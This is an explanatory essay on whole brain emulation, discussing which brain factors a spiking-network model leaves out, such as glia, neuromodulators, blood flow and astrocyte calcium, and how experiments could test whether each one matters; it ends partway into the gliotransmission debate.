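# Glia, neuromodulators, hormones and electric fields: what a spiking-network brain emulation leaves out

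## What a spiking-network emulation contains and what it omits

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer would run a model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that it is still a few decades away. Many plans start from a simple picture of the brain as a very large number of nerve cells that exchange brief electrical pulses at points of contact. A model with only those parts is a spiking-network emulation.

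Brain tissue also contains cells that are not neurons, signalling chemicals that drift between cells, hormones that arrive in the blood, and electric fields that act on neurons without contact. Some or all of these may matter to how a brain thinks. A few theorists hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is the seat of consciousness, which would raise a different kind of difficulty for running a mind on a computer.

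A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, with the inside a few hundredths of a volt negative relative to the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. When it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon's far end forms synapses, junctions where the neuron releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) across a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The neurotransmitter raises the receiving cell's voltage at an excitatory synapse and lowers it at an inhibitory one. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers usually obtain one by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, imaging them with an electron microscope and tracing each cell from slice to slice.

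Glia are non-neuronal cells that include astrocytes, which have branches that touch both synapses and blood vessels; the cells that wrap axons in insulating myelin; and microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. Glia often appear in the same microscope images as neurons, but the wiring diagram that modellers take from those images normally leaves them out.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

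The simplest model neuron in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak in it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in their model of the fruit-fly brain the same two equations:

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})$$

$$\tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

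Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *g* is the input it is receiving from its synapses. Each time an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps by an amount *w*, the weight of that connection, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows the input while leaking back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to rest, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike affects downstream neurons after 1.8 milliseconds. Each synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to the weight of a connection. Because the input fades faster than the membrane can respond, a resting neuron needs simultaneous spikes at roughly 160 excitatory synapses to reach threshold.

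A state variable is a quantity whose current value is needed, along with the inputs, to compute what a system does next. The simplest leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one, its voltage. The fly version has two, *v* and *g*. Strictly, the state also includes which neurons have just fired and which spikes are still on their way. Everything else in the equations is a constant that the modeller sets before the run: the resting voltage, the threshold, both time constants and the weights. In models that learn, the weights also change, usually according to spike timing.

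These equations have no symbol for the calcium level inside an astrocyte, the amount of dopamine in the surrounding fluid, the cortisol in the blood or the voltage just outside the cell. Some of these could be represented by changing the constants. For example, a neuromodulator is a signalling chemical that changes how neurons and synapses respond, usually more slowly than a fast synaptic signal, and a modeller might represent one by lowering the threshold or scaling a group of weights. As the equations stand, the threshold is −45 millivolts whatever the chemistry. Leaving out such a factor amounts to assuming that its influence never changes. The omissions that Shiu and colleagues list include neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) that act over long distances, the animal's internal state, neurons that do not spike, and gap junctions, which are pores that join two neurons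 directly.

### Simulation, emulation and scale separation

The standard vocabulary comes from a roadmap that followed a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by a state *x* that changes according to a rule *f*:

$$x(t+1) = f(I(t),\, x(t))$$

where *I* stands for the inputs. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. An emulation thus reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Exact agreement for ever is too much to ask, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically and two nearly identical copies would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest settling for errors smaller than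 the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer very well, but it will probably invent something plausible if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

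The definition leaves open which properties of a brain have to be in the state *x*. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor without simulating the currents in its transistors. This works because of scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking smaller-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom's other example is a laser, whose beam a physicist can calculate from a few large-scale quantities without following individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting their large-scale flow requires computing the small-scale flow too. Whole brain emulation assumes that the brain has scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also cite an experiment in which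 stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances in a brain do sometimes grow into large ones.

It helps to put the omitted factors into the equation. Let *x* be the voltages and synaptic states that a spiking network tracks, and let *y* be everything else in the tissue. The brain's actual rule is then

$$x(t+1) = f(I(t),\, x(t),\, y(t))$$

and a spiking network can reproduce it only if *y* hardly changes, or if *x* determines *y*, or if the effects of *y* are lost in the noise. Talk of "scale" can mislead here, because much of what a spiking network omits is no smaller than a neuron. A hormone can reach the whole brain, and an electric field can span many cells. What separates a hormone from a spike is mostly time. Its level may be as good as constant over one second and quite different by the evening, so a model without it could pass a short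 test and fail a long one.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of detail on a scale adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Each level from 5 to 10 includes everything tracked at the previous level and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
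| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages, modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
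| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A spiking-network emulation sits at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Level 5 adds modulation states, and level 6 adds neurotransmitter concentrations. Glia and the electric fields outside cells have no level of their own because the scale ranks fineness of detail and does little to specify which parts of the tissue to include. A level 6 model of the neurons could still omit astrocytes. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss glia and these electric fields separately, under "Complications and exotica".

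In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, while two others thought elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least until researchers learned what they could safely leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that fully accounting for what ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The poll is limited evidence because it reflects the opinions of one small, well-informed group; the roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name.

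### The 2008 estimates

The roadmap also rates the complications one by one. Two of its terms need explaining. Volume transmission is signalling by chemicals that diffuse through the space between cells and do not simply cross one synapse. Ephaptic coupling is the effect of electric fields made by neurons on the membrane voltage of other neurons, again without synapses. For the factors that a spiking network omits, Sandberg and Bostrom gave these ratings:

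| Factor | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty if needed | Their grounds, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitters and neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor | Neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium | Nitric oxide and dopamine spread beyond the synapse |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium | Nutrients, hormones, salts and perhaps immune signals reach the brain |
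| Glia | Possible | Minor | Calcium waves in glia affect nearby neurons, over seconds |
| Ephaptic effects | Possible | Medium | Currents change the excitability of neighbouring cells, probably only locally |

For comparison, they rated quantum computation in the brain "very unlikely" to be needed. They rated changes in synaptic strength over tens of milliseconds or longer "very likely" to be needed, and many spiking models already include these changes.

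These ratings were informal judgements, as Sandberg and Bostrom say themselves. The two put no numbers on "possible" or "somewhat likely" and describe no procedure for reaching the ratings. Nobody had tested the ratings by removing the glia from a working brain emulation, because no such emulation existed. The ratings also depend on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom rate the birth of new neurons "somewhat likely", but they think one could probably ignore it in an emulation meant to run faithfully for only a few days.

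The row for neuromodulators covers only substances that nobody had yet identified. The roadmap counts more than 200 known neuromodulators, and from the number of receptors with no known partner it projects about fifty more transmitters still to find. Sandberg and Bostrom don't rate the known ones because they more or less take them for granted, writing that modelling all modulatory interactions is "probably crucial". But a level 4 model, as they define it, has no modulation states. By their own account, a pure spiking network was therefore probably not enough, even though level 4 fell within the range that the workshop favoured.

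### The 2025 definitions

Spiking simulations have become much larger since then. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes models of a human hemisphere with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. Knowledge of what such models must contain has lagged behind. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the importance of glia, neuromodulators and several other features "remains poorly understood", and that most models still omit neuromodulation. They say that which variables are essential is "a strictly empirical question". To answer it, they propose collecting the fullest possible data on small animals (a worm, a larval zebrafish and the fruit fly), building emulations of them, and finding out which biological details the emulations need.

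They also try to define the least a model could contain and still count as an emulation. Their table grades models on seven scales. The one for neuromodulation runs from none, to a single modulator such as dopamine, to several, to systems that feed back on one another. Non-neuronal cells appear only at the far end of the scale for cell types, qualified by "possibly". The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists the entries that make up a "minimal brain emulation": approximately all the neurons, an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, a diversity of cell types, at least point neurons (such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron), and a time resolution fine enough for spikes. The list includes neither neuromodulation nor non-neuronal cells.

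A spiking network with several kinds of neuron and no chemistry beyond its synapses could therefore meet the minimum, though Zanichelli and colleagues describe this minimum as necessary but not sufficient. They say that meeting it gives no evidence of whether the emulation is faithful.

Max Schons, who led the project, the field's main survey, asks for much more when writing alone. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons writes that a "biologically faithful" emulation needs non-neural as well as neural cell types, interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback, neurons built from many compartments, and a virtual body. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons concedes that no official list of components exists, but argues that any viable emulation must include certain non-neuronal cells and "modulatory systems like hormones", and adds that no existing model has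 everything on the essay's list. Yet the guide does not discuss glia or hormones, and whether an emulation needs them remains an open question.

"Strictly empirical" may also be too strong. Experiments can show whether a model without astrocytes stops behaving like the animal, but a perfect match in behaviour would not refute a theory that consciousness is in the electromagnetic field, and Zanichelli and colleagues set consciousness aside. It therefore makes sense to ask three separate questions about each omitted factor. Does it change the activity of neurons at the strengths or concentrations found in a living brain? Does cognition depend on changes in it, or only on its presence, as with oxygen? Can a program compute it, or does the relevant theory require the physical thing itself?

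## How to tell a computational role from metabolic support

If blocking an omitted factor makes performance collapse, the experiment shows that performance depends on the factor, but not whether the factor takes part in the computation. A person whose brain stops receiving oxygen loses consciousness within seconds, yet few people would say that oxygen computes anything. Cognition also fails without the heart, the lungs or a body temperature near 37 °C. Conversely, cognition can survive the loss of something that does take part in the computation, if the brain has a backup that takes over.

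The designer of an emulation needs a stricter test to separate things whose changes the model must track from things the designer can assume are present. Philosophers of science have worked on the related problem of how to tell the working parts of a mechanism from its surroundings.

### Mutual manipulability and its blind spots

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability. A component is a working part of what a system does if changing the component changes the system's behaviour, and if setting the system to work changes the component. Craver, Glennan and Povich turned this into a set of experiments in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). Their example tests whether a neuron called ALML is a working part of a roundworm's retreat from a touch on the head. The experimenter first silences ALML and taps the head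 to see whether the retreat fails. Next, the experimenter stimulates ALML without touching the head to see whether the worm retreats anyway. The last experiment is to tap the head and record from ALML during the retreat.

If all three experiments are positive, ALML is part of the mechanism, provided its activity matches across them in kind and strength. For example, brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and very strong stimulation of ALML can kill the cell. But brushing the head can't kill the cell, so those two findings don't form one causal chain.

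In these experiments, oxygen looks like metabolic support. Removing it stops the worm's retreat, but adding more doesn't make an untouched worm back away, and a tap on the head barely changes the oxygen supply.

Failing the test proves little, because Craver and colleagues say that passing is enough to make something a part but that some real parts will fail. Some of these parts are spares, such as a kidney. Either human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one usually has no visible effect. Others are standing conditions, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the pedal spindle. The bracket has to be there for the bicycle to move, but pedalling doesn't alter it and nobody can drive the bicycle by altering it. Craver and colleagues still count it as a part. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation,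 and Demarcation*, reply that anyone who counts the bracket as a part on these grounds will struggle to exclude gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen. They also object that the 2021 criterion, unlike the 2007 version, offers no way to show that something is irrelevant.

The designer of an emulation doesn't need to settle the status of the bracket, because a standing condition enters a model as a constant whatever we call it. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that the revised account reduces the relation between part and whole to causal mediation, in which one event affects another through a third. That matters little for emulation, because causal mediation is what a modeller has to copy.

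Baumgartner and Casini have another objection that matters more in practice. They construct a small network in which one part responds to the input in only one background state and affects the output only in two others. An experimenter who happens to run each experiment in a background state where it works will get three positive results, with matching values, even though no influence passes from input to output through that part. Neuroscientists risk the same mistake when they combine results from different preparations. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points out that neurons in culture carry unusual sets of receptors, and that neurons in slices often oscillate in ways that are rare in a live animal. If a chemical excites neurons in a slice, and its level rises in a live animal during a task, it doesn't follow that the animal uses the chemical to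 do the task.

### Dials, switches and media

James Woodward, whose theory of causes as things one can intervene on underlies Craver's account, argued in 2010 that causes differ in how specific they are. A radio's on-off switch and tuning dial both affect what the listener hears, but the switch only determines whether there is sound, while the dial determines which station plays. The more a cause works like the dial, the more specific it is. Oxygen works like the switch. A brain needs enough of it to think, but slightly more or less doesn't change what the brain thinks about.

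Counting the settings can mislead, though. A one-bit memory has two settings, like a switch, but it may determine which of two answers a person gives. The distinction depends on whether a variable affects which output appears or only whether one appears. Some cases, such as a volume knob, fall in between.

On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a process computes if its rules depend only on differences between the states it handles, not on what those states are made of. This property is called medium independence. Unlike digestion, which requires actual food, addition can be done with voltages, gears or beads. Oxygen's main role in the brain, like digestion, depends on the substance itself, since cells use oxygen to release energy from glucose.

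Medium independence is a test of a substance's role, however, and one substance can have two roles. Cells use the molecule ATP as fuel, and according to reviews cited by Cao, neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. Cao also warns against inferring that a process is medium-independent because its output is. A chess program can speak its move, show it on a screen or push the piece, and the move is the same each time, but this doesn't show that the process that chose the move could run in another medium. A computer can still simulate a process that fails Piccinini's criterion. For example, a program can calculate how much oxygen a patch of simulated tissue would use, although no oxygen is consumed and the simulated neurons don't need any.

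### Five tests in order

These tools suggest a sequence of tests for any variable that a spiking network omits, such as blood flow or astrocyte calcium.

1. Influence. Change the variable by amounts that occur in a healthy brain. If neurons fire just as before, a modeller can leave it out.
2. Necessity. Remove the variable or block its action. If the ability under study fails, the variable matters somehow, as oxygen does. If the ability survives, look for a spare before dismissing the variable.
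3. Specificity. Move the variable between healthy values and see whether it alters which choice, movement or memory comes out, or only whether anything does.
4. Clamping. Hold the variable constant within its healthy range while everything else runs freely. If the ability survives, a constant can replace the variable. If the ability suffers at every healthy value, the brain is using the variable's changes.
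5. Independence. Where clamping does harm, check whether the variables already in the model fix the value of this one. If they do, it can become a term in the existing equations. If they don't, it is a state variable in its own right, and someone has to measure its starting value in the tissue.

The clamping test matters most, and it can override a positive result for specificity. A car's steering wheel is a very specific cause of where the car goes, but on a perfectly straight road the driver could lock it without changing the car's path. The test's results hold only for a given task and duration. Clamping a variable for a minute may not affect a conversation, while clamping it for a week might prevent the person from remembering the conversation.

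### A worked example

A hypothetical network has two output neurons, one for each side. A light comes on at the left or the right, with equal odds, and then goes off. For the next two seconds, no neuron fires. Then a go signal arrives, and the network has to press a button exactly once, on the side where the light was.

An output neuron fires when something pushes its voltage at least 7 millivolts above rest, the same gap as in the fly model. The go signal is a pair of pulses 40 milliseconds apart. Each pulse pushes one output neuron by 8 millivolts and the other by 5. Three further variables lie outside the spiking network:

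- A hidden variable *h* is 1 after a light on the right and 0 after a light on the left, and it keeps its value through the silence. When *h* is 0 the left neuron gets the larger push, and when *h* is 1 the right neuron does.
- An energy variable *E* runs from 0 to 100. Neurons work normally when *E* is 30 or more and cannot fire at all below that. In health, *E* wanders between 60 and 90.
- Each output neuron has a spike trace *s*, which jumps by 1 when the neuron fires and fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. It raises that neuron's threshold by 2*s* millivolts.

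With everything intact, accuracy is 100%. The favoured neuron fires on the first pulse. By the second pulse, its trace has faded from 1 to about 0.67, which puts its threshold at 8.34 millivolts. An 8-millivolt push is therefore too weak to make it fire again, and the network presses once.

Without *h*, the network always presses left and is correct half the time. Without *E*, it never presses and scores zero. Ranking the variables by how much their removal lowers the score would therefore put energy above the memory that the whole task depends on.

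Clamping reverses the ranking. Holding *h* at either value reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance, while holding *E* at 31, 60 or 90 leaves it at 100%. Clamping the trace *s* at 0.5 or less keeps the threshold from exceeding 8 millivolts, and the favoured neuron fires on both pulses. Clamping *s* any higher stops the neuron from firing at all. Accuracy is zero in both cases, so the network depends on changes in *s*.

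| | Hidden variable *h* | Energy *E* | Spike trace *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| What the variable affects | Which side | Whether there is a press | How many presses |
| Accuracy when clamped in the healthy range | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Can the model work it out from recent spikes? | No | No need | Yes |
| Place in the model | New state variable | Constant | Term in the neuron equation |

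The spike trace can still go into the neuron equation. If a neuron's past spikes came at times *t*ₖ, in milliseconds, then its threshold above rest at time *t* is

$$\theta(t) = 7 + 2\sum_k e^{-(t-t_k)/100}$$

and the model already computes every *t*ₖ. The modeller needs two constants and no new measurement of the tissue. Even a wrong starting value does little harm, because the error shrinks below 1% within half a second.

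The hidden variable *h* is different because the spiking network's current state doesn't determine it. Halfway through the silence, every voltage is at rest and every trace has faded, so a trial that began with a light on the left differs from one that began with a light on the right only in *h*. A model that kept a complete record of spikes since the light could calculate *h*, so whether a variable is independent always depends on how far back the model's own memory reaches. But a scan of a dead brain contains no such record, so a variable that stores something for years would have to be read from the tissue.

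### Doubts about the dividing line

The tests assume we can list the variables, but the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the list is obvious. Cao (2014) argues in *Signaling in the Brain* that if the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. Neurons are the usual candidates, but synapses fit better with the view of spikes as signals, and some glial activity might also count as signalling. The 2022 paper adds that the unit may be smaller than a cell. A single dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, can produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby and rarely affect the cell body. A model neuron with only one voltage cannot represent these local spikes.

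This weakens the independence test, because its result depends on what the model already contains. Clamping is less affected, because an experimenter can hold a concentration steady without deciding which cells are signalling to which.

Cao argues more broadly that evolution has left the brain's metabolic and informational processes "inextricably intertwined". Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, likewise denies that metabolism is mere support and describes the line between the two as "porous". One example is nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through brain tissue and affects both the plasticity of synapses and the distribution of their receptors. Neurons, glia and blood vessels all exchange it. Living parts also change simply through use. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly fires differently each time, and Godfrey-Smith regards this variation, which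 engineers build computers to avoid, as raw material for adaptation and not just noise.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer can really perceive or learn in a coarse sense, and doesn't argue that particular chemical elements must matter. The argument is that a living brain has a mass of finer functions that a computer of the usual kind lacks. David Chalmers imagined a person whose neurons give way one by one to silicon chips while behaviour stays the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that behaviour would not stay the same, at some level of detail. (Whether the missing functions matter for experience belongs with biological views of consciousness.)

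This is a weaker objection to emulation than it looks. A program can calculate the concentration of nitric oxide at each place and time. If clamping that concentration disrupts learning, an emulation that learns will need to include it, and one more variable will count as computational rather than metabolic. An emulation can also differ from the brain "at some level of detail" and still succeed, since Sandberg and Bostrom only require its errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Godfrey-Smith is right that some of the apparent noise is a trace of the neuron's history, and a model would have to reproduce that part. But the spike trace in the worked example also depends on history, and one extra term was enough to reproduce it.

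Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, rejects Godfrey-Smith's project, largely on the grounds that metabolism is modular. If metabolism is modular, it should be fairly easy to clamp, because each module affects the rest of the cell through a limited number of outputs.

Cao also cites a more conciliatory position from Mazviita Chirimuuta. On this view, living matter may be crucial to what neurons do, but the patterns that matter may survive constant changes in the material, as a tornado keeps its spiral. Cao doubts that mid-level descriptions of such patterns exist for a whole brain's ordinary mental life, but is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions. Designers should therefore be cautious about laboratory tasks, because clamping a variable can be harmless in each of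 fifty narrow tests even if that variable matters in everyday life.

The tests have the most trouble with many small effects. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) draws a comparison with genetics, where studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of locations in the genome to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect. If metabolism influences thought in the same way, an experimenter who clamped one variable at a time would find nothing, and would have to clamp many together and then release them in groups to find out which ones mattered.

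### Blood flow and energy supply

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but receives around 20% of the heart's output, according to *A Network Architecture for Bidirectional Neurovascular Coupling in Rat Whisker Barrel Cortex*. It has no significant energy reserve, so vessels supply more blood to areas where neurons are active. In the classical account, neurons affect blood vessels but not the reverse. In 2008 Christopher Moore and Cao proposed the hemo-neural hypothesis, which holds that the extra blood also changes the excitability of nearby neurons and so takes part in information processing.

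Some evidence suggests that blood flow has a computational role. Blood flow greatly exceeds the oxygen needs of active neurons, as *Cognition is entangled with metabolism* notes, but a generous safety margin would explain the excess equally well. *Spatial and temporal patterns of nitric oxide diffusion and degradation* describes experiments outside the living animal in which nitric oxide from vessel walls raised the voltage of axons, and others in which changes in flow altered the activity of interneurons (neurons that connect locally). It also says that the hypothesis has no definitive mechanism. *What Triggers the Interictal Epileptic Spike?* reports changes in blood flow with no counterpart in the neural recordings. The blood may have been acting on the neurons, or astrocytes, whose activity leaves no electrical signature, may have caused the changes. *Vascular Dynamics Aid a Coupled Neurovascular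 Network Learn Sparse Independent Features* presents a computational model in which vessels help a network learn, so a computational role is possible, but the model doesn't show that real vessels have one.

Blood flow clearly passes the necessity test, and it passes the influence test at least outside the living animal. Craver thought in 2007 that it failed the next test, clamping, in which flow is held at its resting level. In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, Craver excludes changes in blood flow from the mechanism of a mental task because preventing the increase would not prevent the person from performing the task. But "performing the task" is too coarse a measure, because a change in excitability might affect speed, accuracy or later memory even if the person still got through the task.

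The level at which flow is held also matters. If performance dropped slightly with flow at its resting level, the neurons might be missing a signal or might just be short of fuel. A better experiment would hold flow steady at the level that the busiest moments require. If performance recovered, the increase in flow only delivered fuel. If it still suffered, the brain was using the timing or pattern of the flow. None of the findings above comes from such an experiment, so the hemo-neural hypothesis remains open.

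Even if blood flow has a computational role, an emulation may need little new machinery to include it. Flow mostly follows local neural activity, with a delay, so a model could compute it from recent firing much as it computes the spike trace. The exception is changes in flow that the vessels produce themselves. *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks* describes groups of brain regions whose blood-oxygen signals rise and fall together because of the vessels, independently of neural activity. If those rhythms also drive neurons, the emulation would need separate state variables for them. They are more commonly interpreted as coordinating the energy supply, in which case the emulation could replace them with a constant.

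Linssen and Koene, who work on emulation, suspect that the effects of cell metabolism and local blood flow could be very hard to detect in behaviour without specific tests. They add that perhaps nobody would want to copy a limited oxygen supply. But they also expect an emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic. By that standard, if a shortage of fuel slows the original person's thinking, it should slow the emulation's too.

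## How astrocytes sense and influence neurons

In the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, the fine branches of one astrocyte wrap around roughly 100,000 synapses (Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy, *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways governing behavior*, 2014). A human astrocyte may reach 2 million (Quanta Magazine, *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*, 2026). "Tripartite synapse" refers to the idea that a synapse has three working parts: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte branch beside them. Almost all specialists accept that signals from neurons raise the calcium level inside astrocytes, but they have argued for decades about whether astrocytes signal back.

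### One cycle, step by step

When a neuron releases glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, some of it diffuses out of the synapse and reaches an astrocyte. Receptors on the astrocyte detect the glutamate, and transporters pull it into the cell. Astrocytes also have receptors for ATP, acetylcholine and noradrenaline.

An activated receptor switches on an enzyme that makes a small molecule called IP3. IP3 opens channels in the cell's internal calcium store, and calcium flows into the rest of the cell. *Calcium Dynamics in Astrocyte-Neuron Communication from Intracellular to Extracellular Signaling* (Nowacka, Śniegocki and Ziółkowska, 2025) describes several other sources of calcium. One is an exchanger that normally moves calcium out of the cell and sodium in. Glutamate uptake also brings in sodium, and when enough has built up, the exchanger runs backwards and lets calcium in.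 Glutamate uptake can therefore raise calcium without receptor activation.

Most of these rises stay within a thin branch. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* (2024) reports that calcium surges through the whole astrocyte only once enough of its small domains are active. A wave can then pass to neighbouring astrocytes through pores that join the cells or through ATP that one cell releases and the next detects.

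The astrocyte can then release ATP, glutamate and D-serine. Enzymes outside the cell convert ATP to adenosine, which dampens synapses. Glutamate acts on receptors on either neuron at the synapse. NMDA receptors need D-serine as well as glutamate to open, and many synapses rely on these receptors for long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in strength after intense use. Calcium also speeds up the pump that draws potassium into the astrocyte, and the fall in potassium outside makes neurons less excitable.

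| Step | Typical time | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron releases glutamate | About a millisecond | One synapse, with some spillover |
| Calcium rises in a fine branch | Milliseconds to seconds | Synapses next to that branch |
| Calcium spreads as a wave | Seconds to minutes | A whole astrocyte, then its neighbours |
| The astrocyte takes up glutamate | Milliseconds | The edges of the synapse |
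| The astrocyte clears potassium | Seconds | The fluid around many cells |
| Released chemicals alter synapses | Hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | From a small hotspot to much of the astrocyte's territory |

Nowacka and colleagues also propose a faster route. Calcium in the fluid outside cells drops within milliseconds during bursts of synaptic activity, and a drop of a few hundred micromolar makes neurons fire more easily. But neurons take up that calcium too, so the drop is weak evidence of a signal from astrocytes.

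### A synapse with one astrocyte variable

The fly model described earlier can show what an astrocyte might add. Let each incoming spike raise the input *g* by *w*/(1 + *a*) instead of the fixed weight *w*, where *a* is the astrocyte's activity, so that an active astrocyte weakens the synapse as adenosine would. The new variable follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{S(a) - a}{\tau_a} + k\sum_j \delta(t - t_j)$$

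The last term makes *a* jump by *k* at each spike time *t*ⱼ. Between spikes, *a* fades with time constant τₐ. *S*(*a*) stands for any process by which the astrocyte's activity sustains itself. The illustrative values are *k* = 0.01, τₐ = 10 seconds and, to begin with, *S* = 0.

When the sending neuron fires steadily at five spikes a second, *a* settles between 0.495 and 0.505, and the synapse works at two-thirds of *w*. Because *a* is effectively constant, a modeller can put that reduced weight into the spiking network and leave out the astrocyte.

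Now let the neuron fire 15 times a second for 10 seconds. *a* climbs to about 1.13, and the synapse falls to 47% of *w* before recovering over the following half-minute or so. A constant no longer works, but the spikes still determine *a*:

$$a(t) = 0.01\sum_j e^{-(t-t_j)/10}$$

with times in seconds. This is a filter of past spikes, like the spike trace in the previous section but a hundred times slower. An error in its starting value still dies away, in about a minute, so nobody has to measure *a* in the tissue.

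The third case needs *S*. Suppose the astrocyte's own chemistry sustains *a* once it exceeds 1, so that *S* is 1.5 above that level and zero below it. With the neuron firing five times a second, *a* can now rest at either 0.5 or 2. A burst of 15 spikes a second takes *a* past 1 after about seven seconds, and when the burst ends *a* stays at 2. The synapse then works at a third of *w*, half its earlier strength. Silence doesn't reset it, because *a* only falls to 1.5, which is still above 1. Two synapses with identical spikes over the past hour could therefore differ in strength because of a burst the day before. Here *a* is an independent memory, and someone would have to measure it in the brain. If it were stored as free calcium, a scan of dead tissue couldn't recover it, because calcium gradients collapse at death.

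Real astrocyte calcium looks more like the filter. Nowacka and colleagues describe oscillations that last minutes rather than days, and Quanta Magazine reports that calcium builds up in zebrafish astrocytes over about 20 seconds of futile swimming. *Neuronal activity determines distinct gliotransmitter release from a single astrocyte* reports that neuronal firing determines which transmitter an astrocyte releases, and that the transmitters have opposite effects on synapses. Modelling this would take two filters with opposite signs, but no independent memory. A longer-lasting record would more plausibly lie in something that changes more slowly than calcium, such as the shape of the astrocyte's branches.

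One complication is that the sum may have to run over every synapse in the astrocyte's territory, not just one. A spike at one synapse would then weaken another that shares no neuron with it, and the wiring diagram doesn't include that influence. *Astrocytes and neurons exhibit partially shared but distinct composite receptive fields for natural stimuli* (Lu, Schultz and Kozlov, 2026) compared the sound features that drive astrocytes and neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice, and found only partial overlap. Pooling across many synapses could produce that mismatch even if each astrocyte were a pure filter.

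The other complication is that *k* may vary. Quanta Magazine reports that when Kevin Guttenplan, a researcher in Marc Freeman's laboratory, applied the fly's versions of noradrenaline to a dissected fly brain, astrocytes that had ignored other transmitters began responding to all of them. A model would then need the noradrenaline level as well as the spikes to compute *a*.

### The dispute over gliotransmission

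Gliotransmission is the release by glia of chemicals that act on neurons. Researchers usually argue about release triggered by calcium, and the debate intensified in 2010 when two groups reached opposite conclusions about LTP in the hippocampus. Savtchouk and Volterra (2018) recount both experiments in *Gliotransmission*. Henneberger's group filled a single astrocyte with a solution that held its calcium steady, and LTP failed at nearby synapses. Adding D-serine to the fluid around the slice fully restored LTP.

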